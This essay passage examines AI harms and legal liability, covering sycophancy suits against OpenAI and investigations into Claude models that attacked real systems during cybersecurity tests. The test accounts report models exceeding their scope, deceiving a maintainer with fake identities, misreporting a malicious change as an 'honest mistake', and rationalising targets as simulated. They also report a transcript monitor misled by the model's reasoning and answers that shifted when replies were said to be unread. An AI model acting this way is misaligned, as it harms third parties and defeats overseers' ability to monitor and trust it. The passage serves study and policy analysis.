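The most serious claims about sycophancy come from lawsuits against OpenAI. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, his parents allege that OpenAI deliberately gave GPT-4o features that foster psychological dependence, including "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions". They also allege that the chatbot validated his most self-destructive thoughts and drew him away from his family. Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, died by suicide in July 2025. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to be sycophantic to keep users engaged, and that the chatbot agreed with her when she did not want to call a crisis line.

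Other suits make similar claims. Seven from November 2025 allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", according to Fortune (2025). Four of the seven users had died by suicide. In December, Fortune (2025) reported that another suit, over a murder-suicide in Connecticut, alleges that OpenAI "deliberately engineered" the chatbot to be sycophantic. OpenAI was fighting the earlier seven suits at the time. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law announced three more suits.

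These are all allegations by one side, and even if they are true, sycophancy may be only one of several causes. The Raine complaint also alleges that OpenAI weakened ChatGPT's rules on conversations about self-harm. The Carrier complaint describes a woman with a psychiatric diagnosis who had mentioned suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT more than a year before she died.

The dates of the deaths help show how far the rollback solved the problem. Adam Raine died two weeks before the April update, and Alice Carrier died two months after OpenAI withdrew it. The Carrier complaint cites a reply from April 21 as an example of the update's effect, but OpenAI says the release began on April 24. If GPT-4o contributed to these deaths, its ordinary versions did, not just the one OpenAI recognized as faulty.

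Ostrovsky (2025) reported in TIME that the Raine family's lawyers have changed their case from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, while OpenAI describes the April sycophancy as unintended. Both sides are arguing about what the company intended, and either could be right even if GPT-4o never wanted anyone to come to harm.

### Ten injuries a year

Small risks add up when a product has many users. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and its sycophancy causes one serious injury per ten million users each year. That makes ten serious injuries a year, even though the chatbot has no aim of hurting anyone and its developer never wanted it to flatter people. Almost every user would truthfully say it had not harmed them. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, and the same invented rate would mean 90 serious injuries a year among that many people.

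Now suppose that a different AI system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of deliberately doing something that seriously injures 10,000 people.

| | Sycophantic chatbot | System that may act deliberately |
|---|---|---|
| Typical year | About 10 injuries | None |
| Worst year considered | Slightly more than 10 injuries | 10,000 injuries |
| Average per year | 10 injuries | 10 injuries |
| Chance of ten years without an injury | Practically zero | 99% |

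On average, the two systems do the same harm. Premise 3 is false as a general rule, because a lack of intent doesn't limit the total harm a system can do. The example doesn't show that sycophancy is in fact as harmful as scheming. If the chance of the deliberate act were 1 in 100, that system would do ten times as much harm as the chatbot, and nobody has a reliable estimate of either rate.

The average also leaves out the worst case. A health service can treat ten more patients a year but might not cope with 10,000 at once, and if humans permanently lost control over AI, they would have no chance to do better next time. That is a good reason to take the deliberate behavior more seriously than its average harm suggests. A clean record would be weak evidence of safety, since ten years without an injury are 99% likely even if the danger is real. Sycophancy may also do much more harm in some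 years than in others, because a single update can reach every user within two days, as the GPT-4o update did.

The other omission is whether the behavior resists correction. If the chatbot's developer halves the rate of injuries every year, there will be about 20 over ten years instead of 100. A schemer that evaded correction would still average 100 over the same period. But this difference depends on somebody correcting the sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues doubt that developers have much incentive to, because users prefer models that flatter them. In one of Ibrahim and colleagues' studies, 54.6% of 500 people chose a sycophantic chatbot over neutral and challenging ones. Conlon and Schwardmann are more hopeful. They found no clear trend towards more sycophancy across 54 other models from eight companies, and their participants liked the extra-sycophantic chatbot less than the ordinary one.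 But if a company leaves the rate alone because its users enjoy agreement, the ten-year total is 100 again, even if the chatbot doesn't resist correction.

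## Whether investigators can tell what caused a behavior

A developer who wants to correct a harmful behavior has to find out what causes it, and so does anyone who applies a rule that depends on the cause. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had attacked real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to have mistaken their targets for parts of a simulation. In September, after a much closer study of what caused the same actions, it withdrew that explanation and said the models had been misaligned.

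### Four incidents and two explanations

The same outside company had built all the tests in question. Each was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a secret. The prompts did not list the systems that were in scope. They stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks.

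| Model | What it did | How its reasoning described the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used login details from one of them to enter a company's database | Part of a simulated internet |
| Internal research model | Broke into an outside system after its own target had shut down, and stopped when it recognized a real company | Part of a replica of the internet, set up for other contestants |
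| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took user data from a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's, and deleted a user's account | A real company that was part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside system and read one person's private information | A machine set up for the exercise |

Anthropic knew of only the first three incidents in July. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed some runs with internet access. It later searched about 481 million transcripts and found the fourth incident again, but no others as serious. Anthropic is least worried about the fourth incident, because the model had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to abandon the task. A fault in the test software prevented the model from stopping.

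The July explanation relied on the models' chains of thought, in which the models often called the internet a simulation. Anthropic now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. Its new account describes two faults. *Biased reasoning* means interpreting evidence selectively, in ways that justify carrying on. *Recklessness* means a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. The second term describes how a model behaves, whereas recklessness in criminal law also requires awareness of the risk.

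The two explanations conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic still believes that none of this would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as planned. The open connection explains how the models could reach real systems, but not why they attacked those systems. A developer who accepted only the July account would fix the network without changing the models.

### What the model wrote and how it answered

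Anthropic mainly read what the models had done and the reasoning they had written. Mythos 5's transcript contains nearly 1,900 actions. The model noticed that a website's defenses looked like those of the real internet. It reasoned that publishing its package on the real site would be a real attack and not okay, then concluded with fair confidence that the site was simulated. When security companies' scanners installed the package, the model treated them as scripted characters in the exercise.

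Such passages show only what the model wrote down, and models don't write down everything that influences them. What they do write can also mislead a reader. Anthropic tested an AI monitor, designed to review transcripts afterward, on this incident. The monitor flagged about 50% of the actions when it couldn't see the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because the talk of a simulation led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

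Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 was simply unable to tell real systems from simulated ones. It showed separate copies of the model each result that the model had received during the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning labeled only about 1% of them that way, attributed 72% to the simulation, and did not address the question for the other 27%.

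This is good evidence that the model could recognize the signs. But the gap between 79% and 1% overstates the bias, because the copies were answering a direct question while the original was busy with something else. The original also had a reason for doubt that the copies lacked, because it had been told in its prompt that there was no internet access. Someone who trusts that statement should discount the first few signs to the contrary, but not hundreds of them. The internal research model allows a fairer comparison, because it spent a long time deliberately testing whether its internet was real. In its reasoning, it counted 31% of the evidence from that period as signs of a real system, while a separate copy counted 66%, which is a smaller gap but still a large one.

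Investigators can also question the model by cutting the transcript off at some point, inserting a question from a human, and seeing what the model answers. Shortly after Mythos 5 had settled on its plan, as many as 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. The share later fell to almost zero and was still near zero when the model published the package. It then jumped to about 40% after a *compaction*, in which the software replaces a long transcript with a summary so that the model can keep working. A compaction changes nothing in the outside world, so the answers depended partly on the text the model was working from.

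The answers also depended on who seemed likely to read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question, and in 27% when the question included a promise that its operators would not read the reply. When it admitted a small chance of harm and the investigators asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled down its actions only 7% of the time. Anthropic points out that contradictory answers cannot all be honest reports of what the model believes, but this does not show which of them are honest.

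A question can also lead a model to mention an idea that played no part in its behavior. Opus 4.7 said in 75% of its answers that it was authorized to enter the company's system. When the investigators then asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live service, the model conceded every time that it did not. The model may have known this all along, or the follow-up question may have made it consider the matter for the first time. The latter seems more likely, because in replays of the incident the model questioned its authorization in its reasoning only 1.5% of the time.

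### Changing the evidence and running it again

In *resampling*, investigators return to a moment in the transcript, edit the model's input, and let the model continue from there many times. This method doesn't depend on the model's reports about itself. It closely resembles Ward and colleagues' behavioral test for intention.

Anthropic replayed Mythos 5's incident from just before the model committed to publishing the package. Adding signs of a real internet, such as genuine-looking security certificates, raised the share of runs in which the model said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But the model still acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of runs, the same as without those signs. In one run it said that the site looked like either the real thing or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

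In another version, the investigators added a line stating that the machine was live on the public internet and not a replica. The model then never published the package by its original route, but in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated place to publish it.

These results count against two simple explanations. Sincere error cannot be the whole cause, because the model carried on after writing that its target might be real, and so took a risk it had identified. The model was also not wholly indifferent to whether its target was real, because the plain notice changed its behavior. It seems to have stopped only when it was nearly certain that the target was real, and to have continued on very little evidence that it was not.

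The investigators also varied when the model read a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since reading it, and never without a reminder. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which a model continues a course of action largely because it has already begun.

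The same method gave different results for the other models. The research model had stopped after recognizing a real company, but its restraint was probably luck. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten turns only 5.5% of the time. It never backed off when the investigators replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, and it always did when they began its next piece of reasoning with a statement that the situation was real. With a neutral opening, it backed off 14% of the time. The investigators needed that comparison because inserted text can sway a model whatever the text is about, as the experiment with moves on a grid showed. When the research model was offered an honest way out, a command for ending a broken task without penalty, it used the command in every run within four turns of losing its target.

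Opus 4.7 responded to statements about permission but barely to evidence that the company was real. It acted against the company's system in about 69% of unedited replays, and in about 67% when a registration record showed that the company was an established business. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to about 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero.

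A developer could use these differences to choose a remedy. Marking permissions more clearly would help with Opus 4.7, and providing a way to give up would help with the research model. Neither remedy was obvious from the break-ins, which looked much alike.

The replays have limits. Another AI model has to invent the replies a real website would have given, and these may be unrealistic. The replayed transcript may already contain harmful steps, so some of the misbehavior may simply continue what came before. AI graders also classified most of the results, because there were too many for people to check. Anthropic therefore trusts the comparisons between edited and unedited versions more than any single percentage.

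### Looking inside the model

If a model's words are unreliable, its internal activity might show the reasoning behind its behavior. Anthropic used two experimental tools to examine this activity. A *natural language autoencoder* turns a model's internal activity at a given moment into a paragraph of English. The *template lens* measures how closely that activity resembles the average activity just before a particular word, such as "perhaps".

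Mythos 5's reasoning described its environment as simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's paragraph indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text did. The template lens found activity associated with uncertainty words at 11.6% of positions in sentences that described the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text. The investigators also applied the autoencoder to follow-up answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless, and it produced consistent signs of rationalization, such as "building a justification for continuing", for 4% of them.

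Anthropic regards these findings as inconclusive on their own. The autoencoder sometimes makes things up, and even an accurate paragraph may describe the text instead of a hidden motive. For example, an answer arguing that the internet is simulated is a justification for continuing, whether or not the model accepts the argument. A trace of the idea that the internet is real also does not show that the model believed it, since people too consider ideas they later reject.

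Of the four methods, Anthropic trusts the written reasoning and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. That is a fair reason, but the written reasoning also misled Anthropic in July. The case for biased reasoning is strongest where the replays support it, because there the conclusion doesn't depend on the model's own account being accurate.

### The search for a cause in training

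Anthropic also looked for what had made Mythos 5 reason this way, but could not identify a single root cause. The company built 12 simulated scenarios that tempt a model to argue its way past a rule, and had an AI grader score the reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. Most older Claude models averaged between 4.5 and 5.9, Mythos 5 averaged about 4, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged below 2. Mythos 5 did better than most of its predecessors on this test, yet it was the most willing of the models to do severe harm in a simulated hacking exercise, so the test captures only part of what made it unusual.

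Milder forms of biased reasoning appeared during training. A classifier flagged 3.4% of Mythos 5's attempts early in reinforcement learning and 2% late. The most common form was reasoning that the tests would not check for a violation. Anthropic thinks its training did not directly reward the habit, because the rates did not rise in any of the five models it examined. But it is unsure how closely these milder cases are related to the incident.

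Mythos 5's behavior in some website-based training tasks looks more relevant. It excused reckless or dishonest acts, such as paying with a colleague's card, by saying that the website was not real. The websites were in fact mock-ups. Anthropic suggests that models trained largely in simulations may come to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. This would explain the incident fairly well, but nobody has yet tested it by training a model without such tasks.

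The evidence about what reduces the behavior is better. Anthropic has training tasks that are impossible for a legitimate reason and that reward a model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with early forms of these tasks and one without them, and released the version without them because its employees found it much more usable. Anthropic now says removing the tasks was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's misalignment. But only the released version was penalized for asking unnecessary questions, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of the missing tasks.

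A later experiment was more direct. Anthropic took a version of the model from midway through training, which averaged about 5.2 on the test of biased reasoning, and trained a new branch from it with more of these alignment tasks. The new branch ended at about 2.8, compared with about 4.1 for the released Mythos 5, which came from the same starting point. This kind of training seems to help, at least in simulations. The result doesn't show where the bias came from, though, because the training could reduce it whatever its cause.

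### An attack during a British government test

Two days before Anthropic's July disclosure, staff at UK AISI noticed unusual traffic leaving one of their cybersecurity tests. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) adds that when a reviewer found the problem, the model called it an "honest mistake", pretended to fix it, and tried again. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

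This time nobody had told the model that it was offline. AISI had allowed internet access on purpose and switched off the usual safeguards. In August, AISI named several contributing causes, including the model's persistence, its internet access, and the lack of any instruction against using the internet in this way. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also prohibited the intended solution. That made the task look impossible, but it cannot fully explain the behavior, because the model sometimes behaved the same way with correct instructions.

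At that stage AISI could not tell when the model had understood that it was acting in the real world. The transcripts were contradictory. Mythos 5 often called the people it was dealing with "personas", but Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* quotes it as concluding, "This is happening on real GitHub, so the consequences are genuine", after which it carried on with the attack. (GitHub is the website that hosts the project.)

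AISI announced the results of a deeper study on October 23 in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues give the full report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They replayed the attack from a compaction just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. The original compaction summary contained misleading words such as "persona" and "sim", which the researchers replaced with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. In some runs they let the model continue, with simulated replies, and in others they stopped to ask it about the situation.

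With about four of the 16 facts added, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16 added, it still continued the attack in every run where it had the chance. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models they compared also frequently attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that this would harm real people.

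The experiment shows that a model can give the right answer to a question about harm and not use it while working. It does not show that a model admits the harm and then attacks anyway, because the answers came from separate runs, and the model that attacked had usually not been asked anything. Depending on the model, only 11–57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about real-world harm. The gap also depends on the question. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether the attack would harm a real person, they found a clear gap in only three models.

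Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in *motivated reasoning*, meaning that its conclusions depended on what would let it finish the task acceptably. They listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For instance, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such files. Mythos 5 used these arguments more often than any other model tested, including less capable ones from Anthropic, so a lack of ability does not explain why it used them.

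The researchers also stress that all the bad arguments favored continuing. This is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because the maintainer really was a person. A model that reached the right conclusion therefore had good arguments available, and bad arguments would tend to support the wrong conclusion even without a motive. Mythos 5's unusually high rate is stronger evidence. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026), AISI cautions that the reasoning, even if biased, may have justified a strategy the model was already pursuing instead of causing it.

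### Better training or better guessing

Anthropic's own study, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published the same day, counts unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. Tech Times UK reports that when Anthropic replayed the attack from its middle or later stages, the model stopped on its own only 2% of the time. In a separate test with added evidence that the developers were real people, it stopped 5% of the time. These low rates fit the pattern of momentum in the earlier incidents.

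AISI and Anthropic agree that newer models behave much better, but they raise different possible explanations. AISI ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often they tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 never. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that improved alignment training may have contributed. AISI cannot rule out that the newer models behaved well because they suspected their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned that suspicion in 2% of runs, and the newer Anthropic models mentioned it much more often.

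The experiment with extra alignment tasks gives Anthropic's explanation some support, because it compared two branches of one model. But it measured behavior in simulations, so a branch that had become better at spotting tests could have produced the same result. To settle the question, investigators would need to observe models in situations that the models can't distinguish from real work.

Harmful behavior can also be hard to interpret when a model believes its situation is fake. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of AISI's runs, but in 89% of runs it correctly described the replies it was getting as made up in its reasoning. A model that attacks a target it correctly believes is fake may be harmless in real situations, but Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such attacks as important evidence. Models also take real situations for fake ones. Mythos 5 described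 real people as made up, and OpenAI has found models claiming to be in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic from actual use.

AISI and Anthropic shared their findings with each other as they worked, so their agreement isn't fully independent. METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, with access to more transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information with it. AISI is also giving METR its transcripts for a separate review. AISI could do little to trace the behavior to its origins because it lacked detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

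### When the instructions may be to blame

The faulty prompts in AISI's test raise the simpler possibility that a model misbehaves because its instructions are unclear or impossible to follow. In 2025, Palisade Research reported resistance to shutdown. Google DeepMind's researchers explained it the same way after a rewritten instruction made Gemini 2.5 Pro comply in every run.

But the rewrite both explained how to comply and ranked the shutdown above every other goal. The explanation alone would have been enough for a model that had misunderstood, but a model that gave more weight to finishing would have needed the ranking. Researchers could tell these two causes apart by giving some runs only the explanation and others only the ranking.

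Gemini's compliance when it faced replacement is better evidence against a drive to survive, unless the model was hiding one.

In the later study of thirteen models, whether a model obeyed an instruction also depended on where the instruction appeared. Moving a sentence doesn't make it clearer, so ambiguity cannot be the only cause of disobedience. Similarly, a reminder to Mythos 5 about scope became much less effective within three turns. So investigators who find that a model was told not to do something still need to check where the instruction appeared and how long ago the model had read it.

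### Which causal claims the evidence can bear

The wholesaler could investigate its missing hospital records in the same way. The developer could replay the night of the deletion many times, adding a prominent note that the hospital placed an order last week. If the agent then keeps the records, missing information was part of the cause. If it still deletes them, but stops when the developer ensures that the error list will be clean, it was probably deleting them to clear the list. If neither change makes a difference, the developer could remove the complaints from the hospital's file and see whether the agent stops deleting the records.

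Results like these support limited claims about roughly how often the agent would have acted differently if given particular information at a particular point. Such claims are enough to choose a repair and test it, at least under the conditions of the replay. They become less reliable as new situations differ more from the replayed one, or as the model gets better at noticing that it is being tested.

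It is harder to show that a model's own reasoning caused its behavior. Anthropic could steer the research model completely by writing the first lines of its reasoning, which proves that reasoning can control that model's behavior. But the investigators wrote those lines. To show that the model's own reasoning had the same effect during the incident, they would have to remove or reverse steps in it and see whether the attack still happened. AISI's edits to the summary were a partial test of this kind, and they changed what Mythos 5 said much more than what it did.

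Claims about sincerity are even weaker, because none of the methods can establish whether Mythos 5 believed in its simulation. Anthropic reports that its own researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. To show how a behavior originated in training, investigators need to run experiments on training itself, which usually only the developer can do.

Investigators can test whether a model stops when someone tells it plainly that its target is real, so a rule could reasonably depend on that. If the rule depended instead on whether the model had honestly believed its target was fake, the outcome would probably have changed between July and September. Anthropic raised its estimate of the danger before that question was settled. When it released Claude Fable 5.1, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low", citing greater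 uncertainty after the incidents. It had already discussed this change in its August risk report.

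## Product liability and negligence: judging the product and its maker

If a patient falls ill because the wholesaler's agent deleted the hospital's records and a medicine never arrived, the patient can sue. A civil court can usually decide the claim without finding out what the agent believed or wanted. In a *product liability* claim, the court judges the product, and in a *negligence* claim, it judges the conduct of the people who made or used the product.

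### Three kinds of defect

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American law that courts often follow, recognizes three kinds of product defect. A cracked bottle has a *manufacturing defect* because it differs from what its maker intended. A *design defect* affects every copy because the design itself makes the product unreasonably dangerous. A *warning defect* is a lack of adequate instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk.

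If the wholesaler had received a corrupted copy of the agent's software, that would be a manufacturing defect. If every copy could delete records without backing them up, the patient's lawyers would allege a design defect. They would allege a warning defect if the developer knew, but had not told its customers, that the agent sometimes deleted data to clear an error list.

Behavior that a system learned in training is harder to classify. Reward hacking departs from what the developer intended, as a manufacturing defect does, yet every copy of the model shares it. The classification matters because someone injured by a manufacturing defect does not have to show that a better design was possible. The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill that Congress has not passed, would treat such behavior as a matter of design, because its definition of design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors" that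 result from the usual process of development.

American courts have two main tests for a defective design. Under the *consumer-expectation test*, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Under the *risk-utility test*, it is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, given the safer designs the maker could have used. Some states prefer one test, and others, including California, allow both. Most people know roughly how safe a ladder should be, but what they expect of a chatbot is less clear. They may expect some flattery, though few would expect it to encourage a delusion. The risk-utility test is easier to apply to sycophancy, because a court can compare the chatbot with a version that flatters less.

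Lawyers often describe product liability as *strict liability*, meaning that a maker can be liable without being at fault. That description is accurate for manufacturing defects. But a court that judges a design defect by weighing risks against alternatives considers much the same things as it would in a negligence case.

### Ten injuries and a ten-million-dollar fix

Someone suing for negligence must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused their injury, and that the injury was not too remote a result. To illustrate how courts judge breach, *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) describes two friends who drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. The damages differ, but the drivers were equally negligent because they took the same risk.

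In 1947 Judge Learned Hand put the idea of reasonable care into a formula, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was ashore. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if:

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without that precaution, and L the size of the loss. When several injuries are possible, P × L becomes the total expected loss.

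The chatbot's sycophancy causes ten serious injuries a year. Suppose each injury costs $5 million and the developer could prevent them all with a fix costing $10 million a year. The other system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of deliberately injuring 10,000 people. Suppose a fix at the same price would prevent that too.

| | Expected loss per year | Cost of the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic chatbot | 10 × $5 million = $50 million | $10 million |
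| System that may act deliberately | 1/1,000 × 10,000 × $5 million = $50 million | $10 million |

Either developer is negligent if it does nothing. The chatbot's fix would be worth the money even if it prevented only three of the ten injuries.

The cause can still change the numbers in the formula. Retraining a chatbot to flatter less would not stop another system from hiding its plans. If a $10 million repair reduced the risk from that second system by only a tenth, it would prevent $5 million in expected harm, and the developer would not have to make the repair under the formula. The developer would then have to consider other precautions, including not releasing the system.

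The two developers also face different incentives. The chatbot's developer can expect claims every year, while the other will probably face none for decades and then perhaps a bill of $50 billion. If that second developer is worth $5 billion, it cannot lose more than that, so its expected cost from lawsuits is only $5 million a year, half the price of the fix. Liability alone may therefore fail to deter the rare disaster, even when courts would judge it by the same formula.

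Some legal scholars reject this kind of cost-benefit calculation for physical injuries. Gregory Keating, whose work Abungu discusses, thinks people should avoid injuring others as far as they reasonably can, even where prevention costs more than the injuries. His standard is stricter than Hand's, but neither standard distinguishes between sycophancy and a deliberate act.

### Risky agents without intentions

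Some civil claims do depend on the defendant's state of mind. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove *actual malice*, meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Suppose a chatbot invents a list of crimes and attributes them to a senator. If the chatbot has no mental states and no employee saw the list, nobody had the required state of mind, and the company might owe nothing.

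Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, want to close this gap. They regard current AI programs as agents that create risks but have no intentions, so they would hold the people and companies behind these programs to *objective standards*, which don't depend on what anyone was thinking. In their view, a company should not owe less care just because it has replaced a human agent with a machine.

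Ayres and Balkin propose two techniques that courts already use for people and corporations. A court can *ascribe* an intention to the program by presuming that it intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Or the court can ignore intention and judge whether the people who designed, trained and used the program behaved reasonably. In the senator's case, they would treat the chatbot as a defectively designed product instead of comparing it to a reckless journalist. The court would consider how carefully the company chose its training data, tested the model, filtered its output and warned users.

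They argue mainly that subjective standards exist to protect human liberty. If people could be punished for honest mistakes, they might keep quiet about things they have a right to say. A program has no liberty to lose and doesn't censor itself out of fear.

One objection is that developers do fear lawsuits, so a company that has to pay for careless falsehoods about politicians might make its chatbot refuse to discuss crimes that politicians really committed. Ayres and Balkin reply that courts don't excuse a malicious speaker because listeners might want to hear the speech. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because they would make an AI company pay for careless falsehoods about public figures that a newspaper would not have to pay for.

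Other critics think that negligence would cover too little harm. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, doubts that it is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk from rogue agents. A hospital could suffer a break-in and recover nothing because the developer had taken reasonable care. Strict liability would compensate the hospital, but it would make developers pay for harm they could not reasonably have prevented. Ayres and Balkin would apply strict liability to AI wherever the law already applies it to people, which leaves open whether it would apply here.

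Shrestha's *Nature, Nurture, or Neither?* separates harms that come from human design, such as a flaw in the code, from harms that come from an AI system's own judgment, which people influence but do not design. The second group fits traditional liability poorly. This is a problem for anyone who has to identify a flaw, but less of one under Ayres and Balkin's approach, because a developer can train or test a system carelessly without having designed the particular act.

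Readers who accept a functional definition of intention, like Ward and colleagues', may reject the premise that AI programs lack intentions. The proposal mostly works without that premise, since employers are liable for their employees' careless acts even though employees have intentions. But an employer usually isn't liable when an employee was pursuing purely personal aims, and a company whose agent had schemed might argue that the agent was likewise pursuing its own aims. The premise rules out this defense, though a legislature can also do so directly.

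### New rules in California, Europe and Congress

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that other people were partly at fault.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces its 1985 product liability rules for products placed on the market after December 8, 2026 (corrected in May 2026 from December 9). Software counts as a product under the directive, and according to DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal*, the preamble treats AI developers as manufacturers. A product is defective if it lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect, and an injured person does not have to prove fault.

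Only people, not organizations, can claim under the Directive. They can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property, and loss of data that they did not use professionally. The patient could therefore claim, but the hospital could not claim for its missed deliveries.

The rules on evidence matter most for unexplained AI behavior. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence if the claim is plausible, and it presumes a defect if the company doesn't comply. It also presumes a defect, or a causal link, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions. A claimant could therefore win without learning whether a model was seeking reward or acting from habit.

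The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley on September 29, 2025, has a similar rule. It would let a court infer a defect, without proof of a specific one, if the incident was of a kind that ordinarily results from defects and was not explained by other causes alone. A developer would also be strictly liable for an unreasonably dangerous defective product, even if the developer had taken all possible care. In June 2026, wtfvote.us' tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, listed no action since the bill was referred to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

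Members of Congress proposed more rules in the fall of 2026. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of agents liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley's support for new AI rules puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes a draft by Representative Lori Trahan, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

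### What courts have decided about chatbots and summaries

An American court can find a chatbot defective under product liability law only if it accepts that the chatbot is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a 14-year-old Florida boy who died by suicide sued the company behind Character.AI, a service for conversations with invented characters. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

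Sycophancy is hard to place on either side of that line. Each flattering sentence expresses an idea, but the tendency to flatter comes from training. If lawyers can show that a company rewarded its model for pleasing users, they can challenge that as a design choice, so evidence of the mechanism can help an injured person's case.

Courts have not yet decided whether OpenAI can be held responsible for the deaths of Adam Raine and others. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* describes families testing that question in a San Francisco courtroom. In *Nazario v. ByteDance*, a comparable case against a social media company, a New York trial court declined at an early stage to dismiss product liability and negligence claims about the design of an algorithm, as *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) reports. Neither that ruling nor the one in *Garcia* established that a design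 was defective.

Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a ticket discount that the airline later refused to honor. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but lost in a final decision. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, concludes that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, since a company would otherwise have a reason to replace its staff with machines whose mistakes it would not be liable for.

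A German court went further on May 28, 2026. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had said that a publishing house ran subscription scams. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) reports that the regional court in Munich held Google directly liable and issued an interim injunction. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the court reasoned that the summaries use their own words, that they contained claims found in no source, and that treating them like ordinary search results would leave victims with no legal remedy. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time it repeats the claims.

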